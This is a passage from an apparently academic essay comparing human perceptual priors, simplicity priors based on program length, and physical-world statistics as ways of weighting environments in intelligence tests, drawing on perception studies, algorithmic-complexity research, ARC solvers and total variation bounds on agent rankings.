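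Other mammals and some AI systems show the same match. *A flexible Python-based touchscreen chamber for operant conditioning reveals improved visual perception* reports that mice also tell gratings apart more easily near horizontal and vertical. According to *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations in the human visual system*, neurons in several mammals favor these angles, and so do AI systems trained on naturalistic films. This suggests that the preference comes from the surroundings rather than from anything special about the human brain.

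But these surroundings are all on the surface of one planet. Gravity makes trees grow upright and water lie flat, whereas an animal floating in open space would have no vertical to prefer. People also chose the scenes and presumably held the camera level, so the photographs partly reflect human choices.

It is unclear how much of the match is innate. *Edge structure influences infants’ and toddlers’ engagement with natural scenes* notes that horizontal and vertical edges already dominate what infants see at three weeks. It also describes kittens raised seeing only horizontal or only vertical lines, which then behaved as if blind to the other kind. In humans, the advantage for horizontal and vertical edges is present by 12 months but keeps growing into adulthood. Experience could therefore produce much of the match, but Chollet's case for the human prior depends on what people know before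 experience.

People seem to expect things to move slowly, and *How long did it last?* explains why this makes small or faint targets look slower than they are. Slow speeds are more common in natural surroundings, but the assumption is hard to test cleanly. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* points out that the relevant statistic is how fast images move across the retina, which also depends on how people move their bodies, heads and eyes.

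### Lifespans, films and pharaohs

People's expectations about everyday quantities can also be accurate. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked two groups of 208 and 142 students to make predictions, such as the total earnings of a film that had earned $10 million so far. Each student answered one question about each of five quantities.

The best answer depends on how the totals are distributed. Let t be the amount so far and T the total. If we are equally likely to come across the film at any point in its run, the probability of seeing t is 1/T for any T above t, so

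p(T | t) ∝ p(T) / T for T ≥ t.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the median of this distribution as the best guess. They found the real p(T) in public records, such as the takings of 5,302 films. Different shapes of p(T) lead to different rules:

| Quantity | Shape of the real distribution | Best guess for the total |
|---|---|---|
| Lifespans, film running times | Bell curve | Near the average at first, later a little more than t |
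| Film takings, poem lengths | Power law (many small values, a few huge ones) | A fixed multiple of t |
| Years in the US House, pharaohs' reigns | Erlang (one hump and a long tail) | t plus a constant |

A film's total takings should be about 1.5 times what it has earned so far, so a film that has earned $40 million should end up with about $60 million. The same rule would give absurd predictions for lifespans, such as a 10-year-old dying at 15 and a 75-year-old at 112.

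For five of the eight quantities analyzed (lifespans, film running times, film takings, poem lengths and terms in the House), the students' median answers were indistinguishable from the best guesses. Their answers about baking times for cakes were also close, although the real distribution is irregular. The researchers dropped a ninth quantity, the length of marriages, because 52% of the students said "forever". The students evidently used different rules for different quantities. If they had made no assumptions about each quantity, the standard rule would have been to double the value they were given, t, every time.

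The students did worse at predicting the length of pharaohs' reigns. They correctly added a constant to the years already reigned, but their constant was too large. When asked directly, another 35 students gave a median of 30 years for a typical reign, which is much too long. For a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years, the real distribution gives a best guess of about 17.5 years in total, while the students' beliefs imply about 23.4. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that the students reasoned from modern monarchs and didn't adjust enough for shorter lives in ancient Egypt.

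This experiment provides little evidence about the human prior in Chollet's sense, because knowledge such as what films earn is learned, not innate. Most of the quantities also describe human society rather than physics. Each comparison uses the median of a group, which could be accurate even if many individuals had only a rough idea of the distribution. The experiment does show that people as a group can learn the statistics of their surroundings well when they have met enough examples.

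### Geometry before mechanics

The psychologist Roger Shepard (1994) argues in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world* that natural selection has built lasting features of the world into perception. If those features hold throughout the universe, the principles of perception might be universal too, and psychology could have laws almost as general as those of physics.

Much of Shepard's evidence comes from apparent motion. When a screen alternates between two identical shapes in different positions, people see one object moving back and forth. Shepard attributes this to an assumption that objects persist. In the real world, an object is much more likely to have moved than to have vanished just as an identical one appeared nearby.

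Mirror images reveal more about the assumption. Rotating an asymmetric flat shape within its plane can't turn it into its mirror image, but flipping it over through the third dimension can, and people see it flip. An asymmetric solid object would have to rotate through a fourth dimension to become its mirror image, and people never report seeing that. Instead, they see the object change shape, often as if one of its arms had turned on a swivel.

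Under Newton's laws, an object's center of mass moves in a straight line when no outside forces act on it. But when the two positions differ in orientation, people tend to see the object follow a curve. They also prefer rotations around an object's axes of symmetry to rotations around the axes favored by its distribution of mass. Shepard concludes that perception follows geometry more closely than mechanics. He thinks this is because geometrical constraints apply to more of what we see, including things that aren't rigid bodies, so natural selection has more opportunity to build them in. He adds that infants respond to continuity and solidity before they respond to gravity and inertia.

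Shepard's argument fits the facts well, but it is weaker evidence than the study of edges because he starts with what people see and then finds a feature of the world that would explain it. The study of edges measured the prior and the world separately, so the two could have differed.

### Where human assumptions fail

People's explicit beliefs about motion are often wrong. Shepard cites work from the early 1980s in which the psychologist Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students about moving objects. Many students thought that a ball leaving a curved tube would keep curving, but it goes straight. Many also thought that a ball dropped by someone walking would land directly below the point of release, but the ball keeps the walker's forward speed. A ball dropped from a height of 1 meter at a walking pace of 1.5 meters per second takes about 0.45 seconds to reach the floor and lands almost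 0.7 meters farther on.

The errors involve everyday objects at everyday speeds, so unfamiliar conditions can't explain them. They seem to affect what people say more than what they do. Someone who draws the wrong path for a ball may still catch it, and *How long did it last?* describes evidence that perception relies on the predictable effects of Earth's gravity. Whether people "know" mechanics may therefore depend on whether we ask them to explain, look or act.

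The longest-path problem is an example of a different kind of mismatch. People easily find a near-shortest round trip between a few points but do badly when asked for the longest. The outline of the points is a good starting point for the shortest trip, which never crosses itself, but the longest trip usually does. For the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the shortest trip follows the four sides and is 4 long, while the longest follows both diagonals and two sides and is about 4.83 long.

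Finding the shortest route and finding the longest one involve the same points, distances and laws of physics, and differ only in the goal. Animals constantly benefit from short routes but almost never from the longest one. Human abilities therefore reflect what has been worth doing as well as what the world is like. The statistics of the physical world alone would not predict the difference in how well people solve the two problems.

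I think people's failure to reason spatially in four dimensions is evidence that human assumptions match the physical world, though it is often listed as a mismatch. Chollet says in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that people are excellent at navigating and fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do so in four or more. Shepard mentions a similar limit with computer images of rotating structures, which look rigid if they rotate in three dimensions but not if they rotate arbitrarily in four. The space we live in has three dimensions, so an assumption that rules out a fourth is correct. The mismatch is the drop in ability from two dimensions to three, which makes sense for an animal that lives on the ground.

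### A game with the familiar cues removed

In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much worse people perform when an environment stops fitting their assumptions. They used a simple video game in which players climb ladders, avoid hazards and fetch a key, and made several versions that each interfered with a different assumption. Some replaced recognizable things with plain blocks, some made objects hard to tell from the background, and some disguised which surfaces a player could stand on or climb. Others altered the physics, for example by changing the direction of gravity.

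Players finished the original game in about two minutes but needed more than twenty when the researchers hid enough of the familiar cues. Some of the critical assumptions were very general: that objects matter, and that things that look alike behave alike.

In the visually disguised versions, the underlying rules were just as simple as before, but players could no longer use what they knew to find them. They were in a similar position to the agent that saw the lamps' patterns only as random code numbers. If the number of actions also rose tenfold, ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule would give such a player about 1%. Human speed on a new game therefore partly measures how well the game fits human assumptions.

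Those assumptions can help machines too. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) argue for giving artificial agents core knowledge so that they can learn naturalistic worlds. They point to AXIOM, an agent that represents its surroundings as objects and masters arcade games within 10,000 steps, far fewer than standard deep reinforcement learning methods need. But people designed arcade games for other people, so AXIOM's success mainly shows that human assumptions suit environments made by humans. To show that these assumptions suit the physical world, we would need to see a similar advantage in environments that nobody designed.

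### What selection can build in

Chollet argues that evolution can encode only information that stays stable for a very long time and affects survival or reproduction. This is a reason to expect human assumptions to match the physical world only partly. The fact that solid objects block each other meets both conditions. Film revenues change too quickly for evolution to encode, so people have to learn about them, and the exact masses of distant stars have never affected anyone's survival.

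Even a feature that meets both conditions may be local. Shepard notes that animals raised without any cycle of light and temperature still keep to a rhythm of nearly 24 hours. The length of the day is stable because angular momentum is conserved, as it is throughout the universe. But evolution has built the Earth's particular day length into these animals, and a species on a planet with a 10-hour day would presumably have a different rhythm.

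A perfect match might not be desirable. In *Tuning Your Priors to the World* (2013), the cognitive scientist Jacob Feldman criticizes the common idea that an ideal observer's prior should equal the frequencies in its environment. He objects that in Bayesian philosophy probabilities are degrees of belief, not facts about the world. His practical objection is that an organism knows its environment only through a limited sample, and if it overfits by copying that sample too closely, it does worse the next time it meets the same environment.

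Suppose a predator visits a pond on one day in ten, at random. An animal that watches for ten days has a 35% chance of never seeing it (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If the animal never sees the predator and sets its prior to the observed frequency, it will treat a visit as impossible. It would do better to keep some probability for events it has never seen. Feldman concludes that whenever an agent is uncertain about its environment, its prior should lean away from observed frequencies and toward a simpler, more even distribution.

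*Playing it safe* reaches a similar conclusion for populations of organisms. It derives mathematically that organisms with limited information should favor simpler models of their environment. Its example is bacteria that occasionally encounter an antibiotic. In wild *E. coli*, between one in a million and one in 100,000 cells are resistant. Resistance slows growth in ordinary conditions, but the few resistant cells keep the population from dying out when the drug arrives.

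This correction matters most for rare events and small samples. People see so many edges in a lifetime that the best prior for edge angles should be very close to the real frequencies, and the prior they use seems to be. But the study of edges can't show whether people's prior is slightly more even than the real frequencies, because its method allowed only smooth curves for the observers' priors and so couldn't fully reproduce the sharp peaks in the angle frequencies from the photographs.

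Feldman's argument also distinguishes a test's physical prior, which should follow the real frequencies as closely as possible, from the prior that a good agent taking the test should start with, which should be more cautious. A gap between human assumptions and the world's statistics may therefore be a sign of good design.

### Fitness and truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman doubts that evolution favors accurate perception. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), which he wrote with Chetan Prakash and others, proves a theorem about two kinds of animal. One uses its senses to estimate the true state of the world and acts on the estimate. The other makes no estimate and does whatever brings the highest expected fitness. The second does consistently better and drives the first to extinction.

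For example, a red fruit might have a 60% chance of being ripe, in which case eating it adds 10 units of fitness, and a 40% chance of being poisonous, in which case eating it reduces fitness by 20. A green fruit always adds 2. The first animal decides that the red fruit is ripe, since that is more likely, and eats it. It loses 2 units on average, because 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. The second animal eats the green fruit and gains 2.

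Hoffman and his colleagues conclude that perception works like the icons on a computer screen, which are useful because they hide the computer's workings. On this view, objects, shapes and even space and time belong to the interface, not to objective reality. If so, there would be little point in asking whether human assumptions about objects match the physical world.

The example also shows a weakness in this inference. The first animal goes wrong because it treats the likeliest state as certain, not because it cares about the truth. An animal that accurately believed red fruit had a 40% chance of being poisonous could work out the expected fitness of each choice and pick the green one. Expected fitness depends on how often red fruit really is poisonous, so whatever shapes the winner's behavior has to reflect that frequency. The theorem is therefore compatible with natural selection favoring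 accurate priors.

Hoffman also argues from animals that can make only a few distinctions. Too little water can kill, and so can too much. An animal that can tell apart only two conditions does better with "safe" and "deadly" than with "low" and "high", even though the first pair groups droughts with floods. But the grouping is useful only if the animal responds to both dangers in the same way. An animal that can either look for water or move to higher ground needs to know which danger it faces. Humans use the same eyes for many goals. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (2026) cites a similar reply by Berke and colleagues, who argue from evolutionary simulations that perception has to be accurate when it serves changing goals.

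Other critics defend the accuracy of particular kinds of perception. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) accepts that shortcuts are enough for some tasks but argues that vision requires accurate internal models. Infinitely many solids could produce the same flat image on the retina, but Pizlo (2015) says in *Philosophizing cannot substitute for experimentation* that people always recover the right shape when they use its symmetries as a constraint. This prior works because many of the things people look at are symmetrical.

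*Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots* (Edelman, 2014) offers the most useful reply for comparing priors. It accepts that what we perceive need not resemble the objects themselves, but argues that evolution should favor perceiving the relations between them correctly. That would be enough to weight environments sensibly, because we need to know which patterns are common and what tends to follow what, not what things are like in themselves. The theorem shows that evolution doesn't select for accuracy for its own sake. Experiments have to determine how accurate our perception is anyway, and for edge angles it is very accurate.

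### Human scale and other scales

Nearly all the evidence for a match comes from a narrow range of sizes, speeds and durations. The edges studied were in scenes a person could photograph, and the durations ran from minutes to decades. Shepard limits his claim that space is three-dimensional and Euclidean to a "biologically relevant scale". The curvature of space matters over much larger distances and near very massive objects.

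*#interfacetheory*, an article by the Psychonomic Society, gives examples of where human perception matches the physical world and where it doesn't. If one thing looks farther away than another, it usually is. But the Earth doesn't look round from where we normally stand, or feel as if it is moving through space at nearly 70,000 miles per hour.

People assume that speeds add, which is almost exactly right at everyday speeds but wrong at a large fraction of the speed of light. If two cars approach each other at 30 meters per second each, people expect each driver to measure the other's speed as 60 meters per second, which is correct to within about one part in 100 trillion. If two spacecraft approach each other at half the speed of light each, adding the speeds implies that each crew would see the other coming at the speed of light, but the correct figure is 80% of that.

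At most other scales, researchers haven't tested whether human assumptions match the physical world. We can compare people's judgments of edges with photographs because people have judged edges all their lives. Nobody has comparable experience of molecules or galaxies, so researchers can often measure only what a person has learned from physics or borrowed from everyday life. Even at human scale, the experiments cover one quantity at a time. A person could have the right expectations about edges, speeds and lifespans separately and still be wrong about how often they occur together, and the weight on a whole environment depends on that.

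## How well short programs describe the world and human tasks

As with human assumptions, researchers can't compare the simplicity prior with the world one whole environment at a time, so they study simpler things, such as strings of bits, molecules and pictures. Some test whether the patterns that short programs produce are also common in nature, and others test whether people find those patterns simple.

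### Short patterns in files, genes and pictures

If we make a string of four bits by tossing a coin, each of the 16 possible strings has a probability of 1/16. If we run a random program instead, 0000 and 1111 should come up more often, because many short programs print them. Zenil and Delahaye (2009), in *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World*, tested whether real data look more like the output of programs than like coin tosses.

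They took 2,000 examples of each of three simple computing devices and counted how often every short string appeared in the output:

- Turing machines with three internal states, which read and write bits on a tape. Each ran for 100 steps.
- Cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all follow one local rule, like the lamps in the earlier example.
- Tag systems, which repeatedly delete symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end.

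They then counted the same strings in 100 files from a hard drive, 100 human genes, and random pictures from Wikimedia Commons that they had converted to black and white. To compare two sets of counts, they ranked the strings by frequency and calculated Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of strings and d is the difference between a string's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Each cell below gives the correlation for four-bit strings, followed by the one for seven-bit strings.

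| Data | Turing machines | Cellular automata | Tag systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-drive files | 0.29, 0.07 | 0.50, 0 | 0.27, 0.11 |
| Human genes | 0.07, 0.03 | 0.39, 0.12 | 0.52, 0.02 |
| Pictures | 0.31, 0.08 | 0.04, 0.15 | 0.24, 0 |

Zenil and Delahaye conclude that the physical world is statistically similar to the simulated one, because each kind of data correlated with at least one kind of device. That standard is generous, since there are three devices to choose from. For four-bit strings, files correlate best with cellular automata, genes with tag systems, and pictures with Turing machines. For seven-bit strings, no correlation is higher than 0.15.

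The devices also rank the strings differently from one another. The correlation between Turing machines and cellular automata is 0.37 for four-bit strings and zero for six-bit strings. Delahaye and Zenil had found much better agreement between other small machines of the same two kinds in *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007). The result depends heavily on the reference machine, as we would expect from theory. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that Solomonoff's priors can distribute their weight in any way over strings of a given length. So we can learn about particular machines from a test on short strings, but not about program length in general.

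Rank correlation also ignores how large the weights are. The strings 0000 and 1111 make up 69% of the four-bit strings from the cellular automata but less than 19% of those in the files. The total variation distance measures this gap as half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of weights. It runs from 0 for identical weights to 1 for weights that don't overlap. Calculated from Zenil and Delahaye's frequencies, the distance between the files and the cellular automata is about 0.50, while the distance between the files and equal weights is only about 0.06. The cellular automata therefore rank the strings somewhat better than chance, but their weights match the files far worse than equal weights do. This is probably partly because each automaton starts from an almost blank row, and many rules leave most of it blank.

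### How far real datasets compress

The choice of machine matters much less when there is a lot of data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, compressed two datasets with bzip2, an ordinary compression program. A compressed file and the code that unpacks it together form a program that outputs the data, so their combined length is an upper limit on the data's Kolmogorov complexity.

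Goldblum and colleagues compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes in its original order and 836.7 megabytes after shuffling. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.36 gigabytes in its original order and 9.69 gigabytes after shuffling. Shuffling changes only the order of the data, so the original order made the compressed reviews 53% smaller and the compressed speech 14% smaller.

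Data made by coin tosses would almost never compress this well, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. At most one string in 2^(k−1) has a program at least k bits shorter than the string, so fewer than one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Goldblum and colleagues calculated that if all strings of the same length were equally likely, the probability of compressing the reviews into such a small file would be less than 1 in 10^1,292,913,987. They measured program length in Python. Using another ordinary programming language would change that length by at most the length of an interpreter, which is tiny compared with hundreds of megabytes.

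This result rules out equal weights but provides very little evidence about which unequal weights are right. Two reference machines can both assign vastly more weight to the reviews in their original order than to the shuffled version, yet assign very different weights to short environments, which carry most of the weight in Legg and Hutter's measure. In addition, people wrote the reviews and spoke the recorded words, so the order in these datasets comes from language as much as from physics.

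Goldblum and colleagues also argue that neural networks are biased toward simple data, whatever the subject. They fed tables of data, on topics such as airline delays, to networks designed for images, treating each column as a pixel. The networks classified the data well, even though neighboring pixels were unrelated. A mathematical bound accounts for most of this success. It depends on how well a network fits its training data and how small the compressed network is relative to the amount of data. So pictures and tables have at least some structure in common.

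For language models, they had to choose a definition of simplicity, and they used the length of the shortest formula that produces a number sequence. They tested GPT-3, an early large model, on sequences from formulas that combine 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 when i starts at 0. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially as this length grew, and larger versions of the model gave simple sequences more probability than smaller versions did.

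GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of orderly text, which could explain the preference. But untrained GPT-2 models with random weights also favored simple strings of ten symbols. Here the complexity of a string was the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0101010101 has a complexity of 2. This measure is narrow. Nine 0s followed by a 1 gets the maximum complexity of 10, although a short program could produce it in most programming languages. The experiment shows that untrained networks tend to favor repetition, which is only one form of simplicity.

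Ebtekar and colleagues argued in 2026 that frontier AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, though they call the evidence preliminary. Even if this is right, the systems learned mostly from human writing, so we can't tell whether their success comes from a preference for short programs or from a good fit with what people write about.

### Why natural processes favor simple outputs

*Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) gives a reason to expect simple patterns in nature. Its argument concerns any fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as the chemistry that folds a genetic sequence into a molecule. Let P(x) be the share of inputs that lead to output x.

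Someone who knows the rule can work out every output's probability and assign shorter codes to likelier outputs, using about log₂(1/P(x)) bits for x. A likely output therefore has a short description for anyone who knows the rule. If the rule is itself simple, including it adds little to the description, so the output is simple for everyone else too. It follows that complex outputs can't be likely. Dingle and colleagues write this as

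P(x) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(x) − b),

where K̃(x) is an estimate of the output's complexity and the constants a and b depend on the rule but not on x.

The argument requires a simple, nonlinear rule with a large number of outputs and many more inputs than outputs. The rule must also produce few outputs like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but a compressor can't distinguish from random digits. Simplicity seems the most important requirement. Roberts's argument that the laws of physics have few parameters suggests that many natural processes meet it.

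Sequences of RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, tend to fold into simple structures. The roughly 10³³ possible sequences of 55 units fold into about 10¹³ structures, and fewer than 0.1% of those structures account for half of the sequences. Dingle and colleagues found the same tendency in equations for the daily rhythm of cells, in rules for drawing plants, and in a model of financial trading.

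They also built a rule without this tendency, which multiplies each input by a 32-by-32 table of randomly chosen 1s and −1s and keeps only the signs of the results. Again, over half of the inputs led to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these outputs were no simpler than the rest. When the researchers instead filled the table by shifting one simple row, the preference for simple outputs returned. So a process can strongly favor a few outputs without favoring simple ones. Such a process would suit the physical prior but not the simplicity prior.

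To estimate complexity, Dingle and colleagues used a method from data compression that counts the distinct patterns in a string. They report that other measures give the same main results, so the bias doesn't depend on one measure of complexity. But its strength varies from rule to rule. The constant a was 0.13 for the plant drawings and 0.60 for the financial model. If one output is 20 bits more complex than another, the upper limit on its probability is about 6 times lower in the first case and about 4,000 times lower in the second. Some of this difference may come from how the researchers encoded the outputs as bits. Still, these results don't single out the rate in Legg and Hutter's measure, where each extra bit halves the weight.

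The formula also gives only an upper limit on an output's probability, and many simple outputs are rare or even impossible. In *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022) measured how much this matters by using complexity alone to guess which of two outputs is more probable, a test in which random guessing would be right half the time.

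| Source of the outputs | Pairs drawn by probability | Pairs drawn evenly |
|---|---|---|
| A very simple computing device | 79% | 63% |
| World Bank time series | 81% | 80% |
| RNA structures | 78% | 71% |
| Random polynomial curves | 82% | 73% |

The time series are the closest to ordinary data about the world. Dingle (2022), in *A Note on A Priori Forecasting and Simplicity Bias in Time Series*, reduced each one to a string of bits and reached about 80% accuracy without fitting past trends. This is impressive for such a crude method, but a prior that gets one comparison in five wrong could still rank agents wrongly. Alaskandarani and Dingle think rare simple outputs are a bigger problem than the choice of reference machine, since changing the machine matters little for very complex outputs, while rare simple outputs occur at every scale. They attribute these outputs to the limits of natural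 processes such as molecular folding, which can't run the short program for every simple output as a universal computer can.

Evolution is a good place to look for the bias because mutations act somewhat like random inputs. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) examined 34,287 protein complexes, which are groups of protein molecules that bind together. They measured a structure's complexity by the fewest different binding surfaces needed to assemble it. Among complexes of six molecules, the most common structures needed few different surfaces and were highly symmetrical.

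Evolution can produce symmetry even when natural selection doesn't favor it. Johnston and colleagues simulated the evolution of tiles that stick together into flat shapes, and made all 13,079,255 shapes of 16 tiles equally fit. The 17 most symmetrical shapes, about one in a million, made up about 30% of the results. Selection can't explain this, so the preference must come from the variation that mutations produce. Symmetrical shapes reuse the same parts, so more genetic sequences lead to them.

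The same seems to be true of real RNA. For molecules of 30 units, a structure's frequency in a database of natural RNA correlated at 0.71 with its frequency among random sequences. Johnston and colleagues measured RNA complexity by compression and report that their results hold with other measures of complexity.

Ebtekar and colleagues explain why such a bias would matter for learning. They go back to their example with 19 numbers and imagine creatures that each compute one of the functions and survive a day only if they return the number they receive. If the first generation contains every function equally often, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth, but if simple functions are more common from the start, the survivors do better. Natural selection needs a favorable prior too, and simple molecular machinery could supply one.

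*Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes that researchers have yet to determine which systems show the bias. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports it in biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins designed to illustrate evolution, but says that clear evidence from the growth of real bodies will probably be harder to find. All these studies concern finished objects or curves, whereas an environment responds to what an agent does and rewards some actions over others. Nobody has shown that nature produces simple environments at the rate it produces simple molecules.

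### What people find random

Most people think ten heads in a row look less random than a specific mixed sequence of ten flips, although a fair coin is equally likely to produce either. They may be judging how likely it is that a simple process produced the sequence. To test this, psychologists need a measure of complexity for very short strings, which compressors handle badly.

Delahaye and Zenil estimated the complexity of short strings in *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011). They ran small Turing machines exhaustively, about 22 billion of them at the largest size, and counted how often the machines produced each string. The more often a string appears, the lower its estimated complexity. The most frequent strings are also the ones that look simplest to the eye.

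The psychologist Nicolas Gauvrit and his colleagues have used this method to study people. Earlier work had linked how complex a small black-and-white grid looks both to its algorithmic complexity and to how often it occurs in natural scenes. In *Natural Scene Statistics Mediate the Perception of Image Complexity* (2014), Gauvrit, Soler-Toscano and Zenil concluded from a statistical analysis that frequency in natural scenes partly explains the link between algorithmic complexity and perceived complexity. People may therefore seem to judge program length when they are partly judging familiarity, much as their judgments of edge angles follow the angles found in photographs. Their judgments of the grids would then be as much evidence that the human prior matches the physical prior as that it matches the simplicity prior.

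In *Human Behavioral Complexity Peaks at Age 25* (2017), Gauvrit, Zenil and colleagues had more than 3,400 people aged 4 to 91 make up random-looking answers, such as imaginary coin tosses. The algorithmic complexity of the answers was highest at around 25. People have to notice and avoid simple patterns to make up a random sequence, so the measure seems to capture something real about human thought. But the study doesn't show that people weight possibilities by program length when they learn or predict.

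Both studies estimate complexity using small Turing machines. Cellular automata rank short strings differently, so estimates from another kind of machine might match people's judgments better or worse.

### Solving ARC puzzles by compression

ARC's puzzles allow a more direct comparison because they were chosen to suit human assumptions. If a program could solve them just by searching for short descriptions, the human and simplicity priors would favor many of the same answers. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) tried this with CompressARC, a system that learns only from the puzzle it is solving.

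Imagine writing the shortest possible program that prints every grid in a puzzle, including the missing answer, which it may fill in any way it likes. A program that exploits the puzzle's rule can be short, and the cheapest way for it to fill the gap should be to apply the rule again. Searching through all programs would take far too long, so Liao and Gu consider only programs of one form:

1. The program draws some random numbers.
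2. A small neural network turns these numbers into probabilities for the color of each cell.
3. The program picks colors according to these probabilities, with corrections wherever they would differ from the known grids.

CompressARC minimizes a length, which is the number of bits needed to specify the random numbers plus the number needed for the corrections. For each puzzle, it starts with random network settings and adjusts them 2,000 times to reduce this total, which takes about 20 minutes. The missing grid adds no bits to the total, so the network can fill it with whatever fits its description of the other grids.

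In one puzzle, lines divide the grid into boxes, and each box's color depends on its direction from the center. After 50 steps, CompressARC had copied the lines. By step 350, it mostly had the right colors, and its random numbers stored little besides the positions of the lines and a table matching colors to directions.

With two guesses per puzzle, CompressARC solved 34.75% of the original ARC's 400 training puzzles and 20% of its 400 harder evaluation puzzles. These scores are far below those of current AI models but remarkable for a system with no earlier training. A standard image network that also trained only on the puzzle at hand solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. But the two networks differ in structure as well as in what they minimize, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from compression.

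The structure matters because Liao and Gu built a good deal of knowledge into it. By default, their network treats a puzzle in the same way after any of these changes:

- putting the example pairs in a different order
- exchanging colors, apart from black
- rotating the grids by a quarter turn
- reflecting the grids

If a puzzle depends on a direction or a particular color, the program needs extra bits to specify it. The rotations and reflections resemble symmetries of physical space. The freedom to exchange colors and the special treatment of black, which usually serves as the background, reflect how people design puzzles.

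Liao and Gu also designed operations that shift a pattern by one cell or carry information across the grid in eight directions, and they used the training puzzles to improve these designs. They believe certain operations give CompressARC particular abilities, such as cropping, filling gaps and joining dots with lines. It can't count, tell whether a shape is connected, or simulate an agent's behavior. Number and agents are two of the four systems of core knowledge that Chollet adopted, and minimizing length didn't make up for their absence.

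CompressARC doesn't minimize the full length of its program either. Its network has about 76,000 adjustable numbers, with different values for every puzzle, and Liao and Gu leave these out of the total length. They call this "somewhat reckless". Even at one bit each, the numbers would take 76,000 bits, whereas writing out a full-sized grid of 900 cells takes only about 3,000 bits. For most puzzles, the uncounted part of the program would therefore be longer than the puzzle itself. CompressARC's success supports using compression to learn, but it doesn't test whether the shortest program gives the right answer.

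Other ARC solvers make the choice of code easier to see. *MADIL* (2025) starts with a plain code that lists a grid's height, width and the color of every cell, then searches for a model that shortens the description. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) describes grids in terms of objects and adds bits only for cells that the description gets wrong. For a red rectangle on a black 10-by-10 grid, listing the colors takes 100 × log₂ 10, or about 332 bits. A code that already contains rectangles needs only two colors, a position, a width and a height, which take about 20 bits. If weights halve with every additional bit, the second code gives this picture about 2³¹² times as much weight as the first.

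## When two sets of weights rank agents the same way

No two sources of weights compared so far match exactly, but a tester may not need them to. Someone who wants to use the physical prior but can only build a test from human tasks might still rank agents in the order the physical prior would give. That depends on how far apart the two sets of weights are and on which agents take the test.

### How far a score can move

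Call the two sets of weights w and w′. Each adds up to 1, so any weight that some environments gain in going from w to w′ must come from others. The amount that moves is the total variation distance,

d = ½ Σ |w(μ) − w′(μ)|.

The half is there because the sum counts the moved weight twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives.

Take an agent whose values all lie between 0 and 1. Its score rises most if all the moved weight leaves environments where its value is 0 and arrives in environments where its value is 1. The score then rises by d. In the opposite case it falls by d, so

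|score′ − score| ≤ d.

The gap between two agents can change by twice as much. In a single environment, one agent's lead over the other is at most 1 and at least −1. If weight moves from an environment where the lead is −1 to one where it is 1, the gap grows by twice the weight moved. Therefore

|gap′ − gap| ≤ 2d,

and a lead of more than 2d under one set of weights can't become a deficit under the other.

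In the opening example, H leads S by 0.25 when navigation, prediction and longest paths have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Changing the weights to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 moves them a distance of 0.1, so H's lead can shrink by at most 0.2 and H must stay ahead. Its new lead is 0.73 − 0.56 = 0.17. Changing the original weights to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 moves them a distance of 0.6. The bound then allows the lead to shrink by as much as 1.2, so it no longer guarantees that H stays ahead, and S in fact leads by 0.23.

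We can tighten the second bound if we know the range of H's lead over S. That lead runs from 0.4 in navigation to −0.4 in prediction, so moving weight can change the gap by at most 0.8 times the distance. H therefore stays ahead at any distance below 0.25 / 0.8 = 0.3125. The general bound guarantees this only for distances below 0.125.

Any two different sets of weights, however close, rank some possible pair of agents differently. Suppose A beats B by 0.1 at navigation, B beats A by 0.5 at prediction, and they tie on longest paths. A leads by 0.03 under weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but B leads by 0.03 under 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. So a proxy can be good enough only for comparing agents whose scores differ by more than a certain margin. If two AI models finish 2 points apart out of 100, the distance between the sets of weights has to be below 0.01 to guarantee the models' order.

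### Tests that share no tasks

Total variation distance doesn't take into account how similar environments are. If we split the ARC puzzles at random into two halves and make a test from each, the distance between the two tests is 1, the maximum, although the tests would probably rank agents in much the same way.

Grouping similar environments gives a more useful bound. Let D be the distance between the total weights that w and w′ give each group, and suppose one agent's lead over the other varies by at most η within any group. Switching from w to w′ then changes the agent's overall lead by at most 2D + η, where 2D accounts for weight that moves between groups and η for weight that moves within them. If D = 0.05 and η = 0.1, an agent that leads by 0.25 under w also leads under w′. A human-weighted test could therefore stand in for a physically weighted one without containing any of the same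 environments, as long as it gave each kind of task about the same total weight and the agents' relative performance was fairly even within each kind.

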